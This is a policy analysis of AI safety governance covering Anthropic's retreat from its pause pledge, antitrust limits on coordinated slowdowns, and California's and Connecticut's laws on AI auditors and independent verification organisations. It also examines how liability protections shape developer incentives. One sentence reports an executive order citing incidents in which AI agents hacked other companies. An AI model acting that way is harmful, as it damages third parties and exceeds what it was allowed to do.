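Anthropic has shown how easily a company can drop a promise it made to itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, and it included a pledge to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant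 lead over a competitor. The policy had allowed Anthropic's board to approve such changes without any outsider's agreement, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to look after its public mission.

Other AI companies retreated too. A report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

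A covenant could make leaving slower or less attractive for a company. It might require six months' notice, a published explanation and a final report from the evaluator, or it might provide that a company that leaves loses a legal benefit it got for joining. Notice would give legislators time to respond, but developers now release new models so often that six months is a long time to rely on an expiring promise.

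A serious argument for Anthropic's decision is that a developer that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, leaving the public no safer. ETV Bharat reports that in July 2026 senior staff at several AI companies signed a statement that competitive pressure was too strong for any one company to slow down by itself. If they are right, a pause pledge needs to bind several companies at once, which antitrust law makes difficult.

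### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a bare agreement between competitors to produce less, even if it had benefits. But when competitors work together on technical standards, courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

Good intentions do not change how antitrust law treats a bare agreement to compete less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition and a profession could not overrule that decision. AI companies that agreed to train their models more slowly would risk having a safety defence rejected for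 the same reason.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's new name), filing a proposed class action in California on September 18. They claim that the companies made an illegal deal to slow down, largely on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They argue that a deliberate slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

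On the public evidence, the claim looks weak. A plaintiff has to show an agreement, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. The executives praised an idea without settling on a pace, a date or a limit on computing power. But the pacing framework that the state lawmakers want would be a real agreement, and their letter would not protect companies that signed up to the framework. A state can shield private companies' anticompetitive conduct only through a clear state policy and active supervision by officials.

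Amodei recognised the problem in his essay and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Each position is reasonable for some kinds of cooperation. Companies can share test methods or use the same evaluators at fairly low legal risk, but a joint limit on training would need protection.

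An informal waiver from the Justice Department would not fully protect companies from antitrust suits, because officials can promise only that they will not bring a case themselves. Private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. Blocking those suits requires a statute, and the Defense Production Act may already be enough. It lets federal officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence purposes, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Whether it could cover a slowdown in AI training is untested.

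A company can avoid most of these difficulties by making its promise to a government, separately from other companies. Anthropic could agree with a federal agency to stop training if a model crossed a stated threshold, and Google could make a separate agreement on its own terms. The subscribers say they do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

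Government involvement also addresses a complaint about legitimacy. At the G7 summit in 2026, AI executives proposed sharing some oversight duties with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the results are enforceable.

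### Chemicals, energy and nuclear power

Other industries have tried covenants with and without government backing. The best-known example without it is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1988, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years the programme had no independent audits, and the association did not expel members for breaking the codes.

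In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed about 3,600 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported toxic releases by how poisonous the chemicals were, then compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that firms could use membership as cover when nobody punished them for doing nothing.

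Later work supports the finding on pollution but complicates the wider lesson. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies in 2013, each covering roughly 3,000 plants and using statistical methods designed to account for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent and cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent. The difference makes sense if companies keep promises that serve their own interests, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. Similarly, an AI developer has a stronger reason to prevent the theft of its models than to prevent harms that fall mainly on other people.

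The Dutch government was a party to the country's environmental covenants. In the early 1990s it began signing long-term agreements with industrial sectors, most of which promised to improve their energy efficiency by 20 per cent between 1989 and 2000. Companies wrote their own plans, and a government agency monitored the results. Firms that joined could expect some relief from new energy rules, while those that stayed out or did not keep their commitments could face stricter conditions in their environmental permits. Participating industries reported an improvement of about 22 per cent.

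Dutch manufacturers would have made some of their energy savings anyway, since companies replace old equipment and like to spend less on fuel. In *Do Agreements Enhance Energy Efficiency Improvement?*, Martijn Rietbergen, Jacco Farla and Kornelis Blok (2002) estimated that between a quarter and a half of the savings came from the agreements and the subsidies and other measures that went with them. That is still a worthwhile effect. An AI regulator would have a harder job than the Dutch did, because nobody has a measure of a model's safety equivalent to the energy a factory uses to make a tonne of steel.

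The American nuclear industry relied more on peer pressure. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams graded each plant, and chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes much of INPO's influence to a shared fear that another serious accident anywhere could destroy the whole industry. By INPO's figures, the typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. The public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tightened its rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

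The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the commission. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little result. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its leadership, and the company's chairman and president left within months. Rees argues that INPO's private pressure works because the commission backs it. The companies in the White House Accord face no comparable threat if they ignore their auditors.

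Nuclear operators also had less to lose than AI developers do by being candid with each other. In the 1980s most were local monopolies, so a plant manager in Pennsylvania could describe his failures to an inspector from a utility in Illinois without losing a customer. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and what an inspector from OpenAI learned about Anthropic's next model would be worth a great deal to OpenAI.

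## How does a state license or register an AI evaluator?

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate the people who check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered auditors from carrying out certain audits. SB 813 lets an evaluator apply for a second, voluntary status as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes. A legal summary on Mondaq describes California as the first state to regulate who may audit AI.

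Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 states this explicitly, and AB 1405 places its duties on auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bills, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

The registration rule applies only to a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether OpenAI follows its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to do, would probably count. METR's attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol probably would not, because METR was testing the model's capabilities, not whether OpenAI's controls met a legal duty. Much of what today's evaluators do may therefore need no registration.

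### Getting on the register

Suppose that fifteen engineers in Oakland set up a nonprofit called Alder, and that its first client is a frontier developer called Corvid, which wants to know whether it is following its own safety framework.

Alder starts by registering with the agency. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), Alder provides its name and contact details, a list of the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, and a description of itself of up to 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. Alder may black out trade secrets in the procedure. The agency issues a registration number, which Alder must display on its advertising, and publishes Alder's details online beside a notice that California does not endorse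 it. Alder has 90 days to update its details after any material change.

AB 1405 requires an auditor to assign people who together have the right knowledge and skills, but Alder decides for itself whether its engineers do, and the agency doesn't have to test them. From 2029 an auditor will need to be on the register to work, which makes registration resemble a licence, but a weak auditor can still register by filling in the forms properly. The agency can adopt stricter professional standards later.

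Alder also pays an annual fee. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Alder could not afford that, though a large accounting firm easily could. The agency can charge less, but the state would then have to cover the rest.

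AB 1405 leaves unclear whether Corvid's own internal audit team would have to register too. The bill defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, but its ban covers any "person" who conducts a covered audit. The agency could settle this by regulation.

### What the auditor may and may not do

Alder next has to decide who will work on the audit. One of its engineers, Priya, left Corvid eight months ago. Alder cannot assign her if, during the past 12 months, she had a material role at Corvid in whatever Alder is now auditing. She has to wait another four months if she ran Corvid's model-monitoring system and the audit covers it, but she can start at once if she worked on Corvid's billing software.

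Corvid may also want to hire Alder's lead auditor. He cannot accept or negotiate for a job there during the audit, but he can start negotiating the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited. That rule would have done more to discourage auditors from being lenient with a future employer. It would also have made auditing less attractive to engineers, who can usually earn more at a developer, so the legislature had some reason to drop it.

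Alder may not audit its own work, so if it designed Corvid's monitoring system, another auditor has to check that system. Alder also may not have a financial, business or other relationship with Corvid that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such a relationship.

The audit must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few such standards exist for frontier AI, so Alder will often have to choose its own method and defend it, and two registered auditors could examine the same developer in very different ways.

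When Alder finishes the audit, it writes a report for Corvid. The report has to set out the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, and, where appropriate, a suggested remedy for each deficiency. It also has to cover whether Corvid followed its internal safety rules within that scope, and what Alder could not assess. If Corvid refused to hand over its training logs and this left a material gap in the evidence, Alder has to record that. Alder signs and dates a statement that it followed the law, and keeps the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, which gives an investigator time to reconstruct what happened.

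The duty to describe gaps in access improves on current practice, in which an evaluator's candour depends partly on its contract. But Alder owes the report only to Corvid, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. If Alder finds that Corvid has been ignoring its safety framework for a year, its contract with Corvid will largely determine whether it can tell anyone else.

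Alder may not prevent its employees from going to the attorney general, the labour commissioner or the agency when they have reasonable cause to believe that it is breaking AB 1405, and it may not retaliate if they do. This provision covers misconduct by the auditor, so it protects an employee who reports that Alder let Priya work on the wrong audit, but not one whose only concern is that Corvid's model is dangerous.

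Any individual can report a registered auditor through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. A violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give its reasons in writing and allow the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own. From 2029, removal would still be a heavy penalty because the auditor could no longer sell covered audits, but a regulator would hesitate to use it for a small offence.

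Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they comply with their profession's own standards. When the agency finds that an accounting firm has broken the law, it refers the firm to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This arrangement spares accountants a second set of rules on conflicts of interest, which their profession has dealt with for decades. It also leaves a board that specialises in accounting to judge whether a firm audited an AI developer competently.

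### Becoming an IVO

Alder can now apply for the second tier. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted law, which defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods to use. The agency does assess competence at this stage. Alder submits its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use, along with documents that let the agency check its claims.

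SB 813 leaves the exact criteria to the agency but lists four matters it must consider:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics for doing so;
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise;
- how it manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

An IVO may charge a developer market rates, but its payment must never depend on the result. It must also have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses.

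A strict reading of that last condition would exclude embedded evaluators, who have the best access. METR's staff at Anthropic rely on the company's offices, hardware and tools, so someone could fairly call them operationally dependent on it. The agency could read the condition more narrowly, as a ban on arrangements that let a developer control an evaluator's conclusions. The rest of the clause supports this reading, since it goes on to require that evaluators reach their conclusions free from the assessed party's control.

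Alder sends a report to the agency and the legislature every year, the first no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises Alder's standards and methods and describes any changes to its application details, or to the governance and funding that affect its independence. The law does not require Alder to name its clients, list its findings or state how many systems it judged unsafe, so legislators may not learn whether IVOs make any difference. Alder may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years.

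The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. SB 813 does not specify what happens to Alder's past audits if Alder loses its designation, whereas Ball's proposal would strip all of Alder's clients of their legal protection.

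An IVO gets fairly little in return for all this. SB 813 reserves no work for IVOs, so a registered auditor without the designation can do the same audits. A court may treat an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The main benefit to Alder is probably that it can show clients that the state has looked at its qualifications.

An earlier version of the law would have given the state a larger role. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety and also allowed an auditor to assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". Amendments on August 24, six days before the final votes, removed the commission and the instructions for the state to develop standards, according to a letter from BSA, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that welcomed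 the change.

Those amendments matter more for legitimacy than any of the procedural rules. The enacted SB 813 keeps the approved private bodies of Hadfield and Clark's model, but the government doesn't set an outcome for them to achieve. The agency instead considers existing standards and convenes working groups to help it identify suitable ones. The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency is to consult consumer groups, unions and other civil society organisations only "as appropriate". An elected government will therefore approve the evaluators, but the evaluators and the people who write the standards they use will largely decide how much risk is acceptable.

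### The timetable

Newsom brought some of the work forward on September 18, nine days after signing the laws. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), he cites recent incidents, some unnoticed for months, in which AI agents hacked other companies, and he blames Congress for failing to act.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| The agency publishes the application rules and criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
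| The agency opens the register of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| The ban on unregistered covered audits begins | January 1, 2029 | No change |

The order sets December 1, 2027, as the date for the register. Mondaq's summary gives December 1 in one passage but May 1 in another, and May 1 applies only to the IVO criteria. Because the order does not mention the ban, auditors will be able to register 13 months before they have to. Neither the laws nor the order sets a date for designating the first IVO.

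The faster dates are also less secure than the dates in the two laws, which only the legislature can change. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either of the new deadlines, and his successor can withdraw the order, which would leave only the dates in the laws. Even if the order stays in force, it creates no rights enforceable against the state, so an auditor still waiting for the register in 2028 could not rely on it to sue over the missed deadline.

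The order also asked the agency for recommendations by November 16, 2026, on tougher measures, including a requirement that large frontier developers have IVOs on site. If California adopted that requirement, these developers would have to use IVOs, and evaluators would need IVO status to do the work.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's scheme is smaller and requires more of each applicant. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as HB 5222, instructs the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs for a voluntary pilot. The provision takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031. The pilot replaced a very similar one that legislators had already passed in SB 5, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

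An applicant in California has to show that it is competent to assess risk, and one in Connecticut also has to propose how much risk is acceptable. Suppose Alder applies in Connecticut to verify chatbots for the risk of encouraging self-harm. It would have to define an acceptable level of that risk, choose a metric and set a target. It might propose that a chatbot should give a harmful reply in no more than one in 10,000 test conversations with a distressed user. Alder would also have to name the data behind the target and explain how it would keep checking the chatbot after the first test. The department then approves or rejects the application.

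The act names broad categories of harm, such as personal injury, property damage and loss of privacy, but the applicant proposes the level of risk and the target. The act therefore only partly fits the description given by Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, of a pilot in which "the state sets outcome-based safety goals" and private experts develop the technical criteria. An official can refuse a target that is too lax, which gives the public some control. But approving a proposed target is easier than choosing one, and a small department with few AI specialists may find it hard to argue that one in 10,000 should be one in 100,000.

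Connecticut is stricter than California about results. An IVO must reassess a model, and suspend its verification if necessary, when the developer materially changes the model's training data, intended use or setting. The consumer protection commissioner can revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. This gives an IVO a reason to care what happens after it issues a certificate. California's grounds for suspension include no equivalent, although a disaster might well cast doubt on an IVO's competence.

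The department has to evaluate the pilot with a public policy institute at the University of Connecticut by the end of 2028, and recommend whether to extend or change it. That is only 15 months after the pilot starts, and approving the IVOs will take up some of that time. The evaluation will probably show whether any developers signed up, but it is unlikely to show whether verified models cause less harm, since a handful of IVOs will have had about a year to check them.

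### Virginia, Ohio, Illinois and Massachusetts

Virginia considered a true licence but settled for a study. As introduced, HB 797 would have required IVOs to apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The enacted version, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission on technology to study the feasibility and cost of an IVO framework. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider whether a licensing scheme would work and which agency could run it. Legislators gave the study $25,000, whereas California's agency expected to spend millions each year on its register. The bill and its Senate twin, SB 384, passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, as Fathom reported when the governor signed them in April 2026. These margins are weak evidence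 of how a licensing bill would fare, because a study is easy to support.

Ohio's HB 628 would give IVOs the job that Virginia is only studying.

Illinois and Massachusetts have focused on developers. According to Ya Libnan, Illinois' SB 315 requires companies to adopt safety frameworks for frontier AI and a third party to report every year on whether they comply. A Massachusetts Senate bill would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supports the Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI has supported a narrower version.

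| Measure | What the state does | What the outsider checks | Must developers take part? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Registers auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | No, but auditors must register | Signed September 2026 |
| California, SB 813 | Designates expert auditors as IVOs | Risks from AI systems and models | No | Signed September 2026 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Approves up to five IVOs | Models, against targets each IVO proposes | No | Enacted; starts October 2027 |
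| Virginia, HB 797 and SB 384 | Studies an IVO framework | Nothing yet | No | Signed April 2026; study due November 1, 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires a yearly outside report | Whether a developer follows its own framework | Yes | Governor J.B. Pritzker was promoting it in September 2026 |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Would require evaluations every four months | The models themselves | Yes | Proposed as of September 2026 |

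Illinois relies on audits, while Massachusetts relies on evaluations. A developer with a weak framework could pass an Illinois audit by following that framework, but an evaluator in Massachusetts might find the developer's model dangerous whatever the framework requires. However, the Massachusetts approach depends on evaluation methods that METR and others still regard as unreliable, whereas an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised.

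California has rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois requires developers to get an outside report, so they cannot avoid scrutiny by refusing to buy one. A state that combined California's auditor rules with Illinois's outside-report requirement would come much closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, though its government would still not set the required outcomes.

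### Europe and Dubai

The European Union already approves private organisations to check many products, and its AI Act extends this practice to some high-risk AI systems. Each member state appoints an authority that assesses private testing organisations and designates those that qualify as "notified bodies". A notified body must be independent of the companies whose systems it assesses, employ competent staff and normally carry liability insurance. The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation.

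A notified body must assess certain products before they are sold, including medical devices that rely on AI for safety and already need outside approval. Many other high-risk systems need only a check by the company that makes them. The scheme does not require notified bodies to approve general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it does little to protect Europeans from the risks that most worry frontier evaluators.

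Unlike SB 813, the AI Act specifies what happens to a company's certificate when its checker loses its status. The certificate can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and another notified body takes responsibility for it. Because this protects innocent clients more than Ball's rule does, it also gives clients less incentive to avoid a lax checker.

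The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own commercial laws, handles AI certification through its data protection rules. Regulation 10, which dates from 2023, covers autonomous systems that process personal data. A company using such a system for high-risk processing must meet the audit and certification requirements of the centre's data protection commissioner, and accredited bodies can do the certifying. The duty applies to companies that use AI as well as those that supply it, so a bank in the zone has a reason to demand a certificate from its supplier, even if the supplier is based in California and has no duty there to get one.

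### Does each state need its own list?

BSA still objected to SB 813 after the August amendments, mainly on the grounds that a state-specific framework for IVOs "remains premature". The worry is that each state will approve evaluators on its own terms. Alder's qualifications might satisfy California, but Connecticut would also want its risk targets, and neither state would recognise the other's approval. A developer that wanted recognised verification in ten states might have to pay for several overlapping assessments of the same model.

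The supporters' answer is partly in the text of the law. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, and Fathom has argued that independent verification can keep pace with AI better than conventional regulation can. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept reports that a company prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, if they meet California's. Mondaq points out that this does not make an ISO 42001 audit automatically equivalent, since someone still has to compare it with California's requirements and fill any gaps. Connecticut's evaluators must recommend legislation for mutual recognition with other states where it would be useful. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported SB 813 and AB 1405 as complementary parts of one framework, although that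 concerns only how California's two laws fit with each other.

BSA is right that the standards are immature, and AB 1405 reflects this by requiring auditors to follow them only where they exist. But waiting would not necessarily produce better ones. Both Alder and the agency that has to decide whether it is competent will learn things about testing that they would not learn from a national standards committee. The harm from fragmentation is also modest while IVO status is voluntary, because a developer can ignore any state whose scheme is too much trouble. That harm would rise sharply if several states required audits and each accepted only the evaluators on its own list, unless Congress created a single federal licence.

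## What legal protection do developers and evaluators get?

Neither California nor Connecticut requires a developer to hire an evaluator, so a developer that volunteers must expect some benefit. Legislators have mostly offered help in court. Its value depends on what each side has to prove after a model harms someone.

In an ordinary negligence case against Corvid, the fictional developer that hired Alder, the injured person has to prove that Corvid was probably careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. A certificate or audit can change this in four ways, listed from strongest to weakest protection.

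| Form of protection | What Corvid must prove | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | That the immunity covers it | That an exception applies, since proof of carelessness is not enough |
| Affirmative defence | Whatever facts the defence requires, such as a valid certificate | The usual case, which still fails if Corvid proves the defence |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | That it held the certificate | That Corvid was careless despite the certificate |
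| Evidence a court may weigh | Nothing in particular, though it can offer the audit as a sign of care | The usual case, and the audit may help to prove it |

An affirmative defence can be almost as strong as immunity if Corvid only has to prove that it held a certificate. It is much weaker if Corvid has to prove that it followed good safety practice, because the court then examines much the same conduct as it would in an ordinary case.

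A rebuttable presumption can be weak because the injured person already has to prove carelessness. If the presumption disappears once they produce some evidence, they are roughly where they started. The presumption would help Corvid far more if the law required unusually convincing evidence to overcome it. Even then, it would not help against a strict product liability claim, in which a seller can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. American courts are still working out when AI software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward over a teenager's suicide.

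### How SB 813 lost its shield

The March 2025 text of SB 813 gave an affirmative defence to anyone sued for personal injury or property damage over a certified model. The defendant only had to show that an MRO, one of the bill's private certifiers, had certified the model at the time of the injury. The only exception was intentional misconduct. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield". The California Senate Judiciary Committee called it civil immunity, which fairly described its effect.

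The committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified AI system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee also worried that companies using certified systems would avoid looking for dangers, since knowing less would make it harder to show that they had caused harm intentionally.

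SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, and the committee passed the bill 10–0. The new version protected only developers, so the car company in the committee's example could again have been sued. A claimant could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary" to it. That wording appears to describe the weak kind of presumption, although a court might have interpreted it as a stronger one.

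The California Senate Appropriations Committee warned that the presumption could encourage more claims and more complicated proceedings, and it put staff costs at about $10,500 for each day in court. The bill stalled in the committee on May 23, 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025).

The version of the bill that returned in January 2026 had no liability clause, judging by the California Senate Rules Committee's summary. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". It had also opposed the bill in April 2025, when the bill offered near-immunity as an incentive.

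In July 2026, a California State Assembly committee proposed a much weaker clause, which would count an audit performed under a published state standard as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The final law keeps most of that wording. Under the text reproduced by GovBuddy, the fact that an audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

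This clause makes the audit relevant without making it evidence of reasonable care, so it does not favour developers. A claimant can still cite any warning in the audit that Corvid ignored. The clause applies whether or not Corvid did well in the audit, and it does not require the auditor to be an IVO.

The clause probably changes little in court, because California judges could already admit an audit that helped show whether a company had been careful. It will also have nothing to apply to when SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, because the state still has to identify the standards.

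A seemingly small change in the clause's wording may cause trouble later. The July version covered standards "published" by a state commission, which had to list each one with its date and the kinds of AI it applied to, so a judge could have looked them up. When legislators removed the commission in August, they changed "published" to "identified". BSA, the software trade group, objected that the bill does not specify who identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether it fits the case.

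BSA also feared that the clause would push companies to buy audits defensively, although the law makes them voluntary. It asked the legislature to add that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The final text partly meets this request by preventing liability based solely on a failure to comply with a standard. A claimant can still argue that a careful company would have bought an audit, as claimants could before SB 813.

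### Connecticut's rule

Connecticut's pilot also gives companies that pass verification "evidentiary support in private civil litigation", according to Fathom. That description suggests a verified developer could present its verification as evidence that it took care, though the claimant could still try to prove that it was careless. This protection would be weaker than the presumption that California considered in 2025.

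The reward is still more clearly meant for developers than California's clause, because it goes to companies whose models pass. Connecticut's IVOs also have to set a target for a particular risk, so a verification should be more informative about some injuries than others. A developer whose chatbot passed a test for encouraging self-harm would have useful evidence if a user's family sued over a suicide, but the verification would have little bearing on a claim that the chatbot had leaked medical records.

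Connecticut may revisit these rules soon. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) created a working group to evaluate the laws under which states set up IVOs and to develop proposals for a specialist technology court. The group must report by February 1, 2027. Judges who regularly handled AI cases might be better at telling a rigorous verification from a superficial one.

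### Would Corvid pay for an audit?

As an illustration, suppose Corvid expects a new product to cause one serious accident, leading to a $100 million claim with a 30 per cent chance of success, so its expected liability is $30 million. An audit costs $1.5 million. Corvid could also spend $5 million on extra monitoring that the certificate does not require, which would make the accident one-third less likely.

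The table uses a different assumed chance of Corvid losing for each form of protection. For the affirmative defence, which resembles the original one in SB 813, it uses a 1 per cent chance that the claimant proves intentional misconduct. Total costs include the audit, except where Corvid has no certificate.

| Protection | Chance of losing the claim | Expected liability before monitoring | Total cost without monitoring | Total cost with monitoring |
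|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 30% | $30 million | $30 million | $25 million |
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | $1.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Affirmative defence | 1% | $1 million | $2.5 million | $7.2 million |
| Strong presumption | 12% | $12 million | $13.5 million | $14.5 million |
| Weak presumption | 27% | $27 million | $28.5 million | $24.5 million |
| Evidence only | 29% | $29 million | $30.5 million | $25.8 million |

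Without a certificate, Corvid's cheapest choice is to buy the monitoring, which brings its total cost to $25 million. If the law offered immunity, the affirmative defence or the strong presumption, Corvid would get certified and stop paying for the monitoring. If the $100 million claim reflects the real harm, the monitoring would have cost $5 million and spared the victims an average of $33 million.

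The weak presumption works better because Corvid gets certified and keeps the monitoring, though this saves it only $500,000. The evidence rule would save Corvid less than the audit costs.

With these figures, protection achieves both aims only if it leaves Corvid with an expected liability between $15 million and $27.75 million before monitoring. Below that range, monitoring costs Corvid more than it saves, and above it, the certificate is not worth the price of the audit. A legislature could not calculate this range for real developers because it would not know their chances of losing, and the range would differ for each developer.

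A certifier could also require the monitoring as a condition of the certificate. Corvid would accept this in return for immunity, because its total cost would be $6.5 million instead of $25 million. The best argument for strong protection is that it lets certifiers insist on expensive precautions. But the certifier has to know which precautions to require, and the Judiciary Committee doubted that any certification process could identify in advance all the risks of systems that keep changing after release.

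Strong protection also appeals most to the developers that need oversight. Immunity would be worth $3.5 million to a careful developer with a 5 per cent chance of losing the same claim, and more than $40 million to a careless one with a 60 per cent chance. A strict certifier might turn the careless developer away or make it improve, but a lenient one would certify it and so give it immunity.

The evidence rule looks even worse if the audit might go badly. Suppose one audit in ten produced a damaging report that raised the claimant's chances to 50 per cent. Corvid's average chance of losing would then be about 31 per cent, slightly higher than with no audit, unless it fixed the problem before anyone was hurt. But a popular model might face dozens of claims, and one audit could help with all of them. The calculation also leaves out customers who might pay more for an audited product.

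### The case against the shield

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent lawyers for injured people, argued in 2025 that SB 813's defence was either unnecessary or unfair. If a certifier set good standards, a developer could already tell a court that it had followed them. If the standards were poor, people hurt by the developer's product would lose their claims because of the certifier's mistake.

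A coalition of consumer, children's and technology groups imagined an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability as long as its system was certified and the developer had not meant to shoot down the plane. The coalition thought that requiring oversight would be a simpler way to get developers to accept it.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill too, even though some of its members stood to benefit. It complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no clear meaning, that the attorney general lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers, and that the bill kept industry out of those certifiers. In 2026 it asked whether the proposed commission's standards would be guidance or benchmarks that companies had to meet in practice, and whether the public would get the usual chance to comment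 on them. The final law has no commission, but it leaves open how much weight courts will give the standards.

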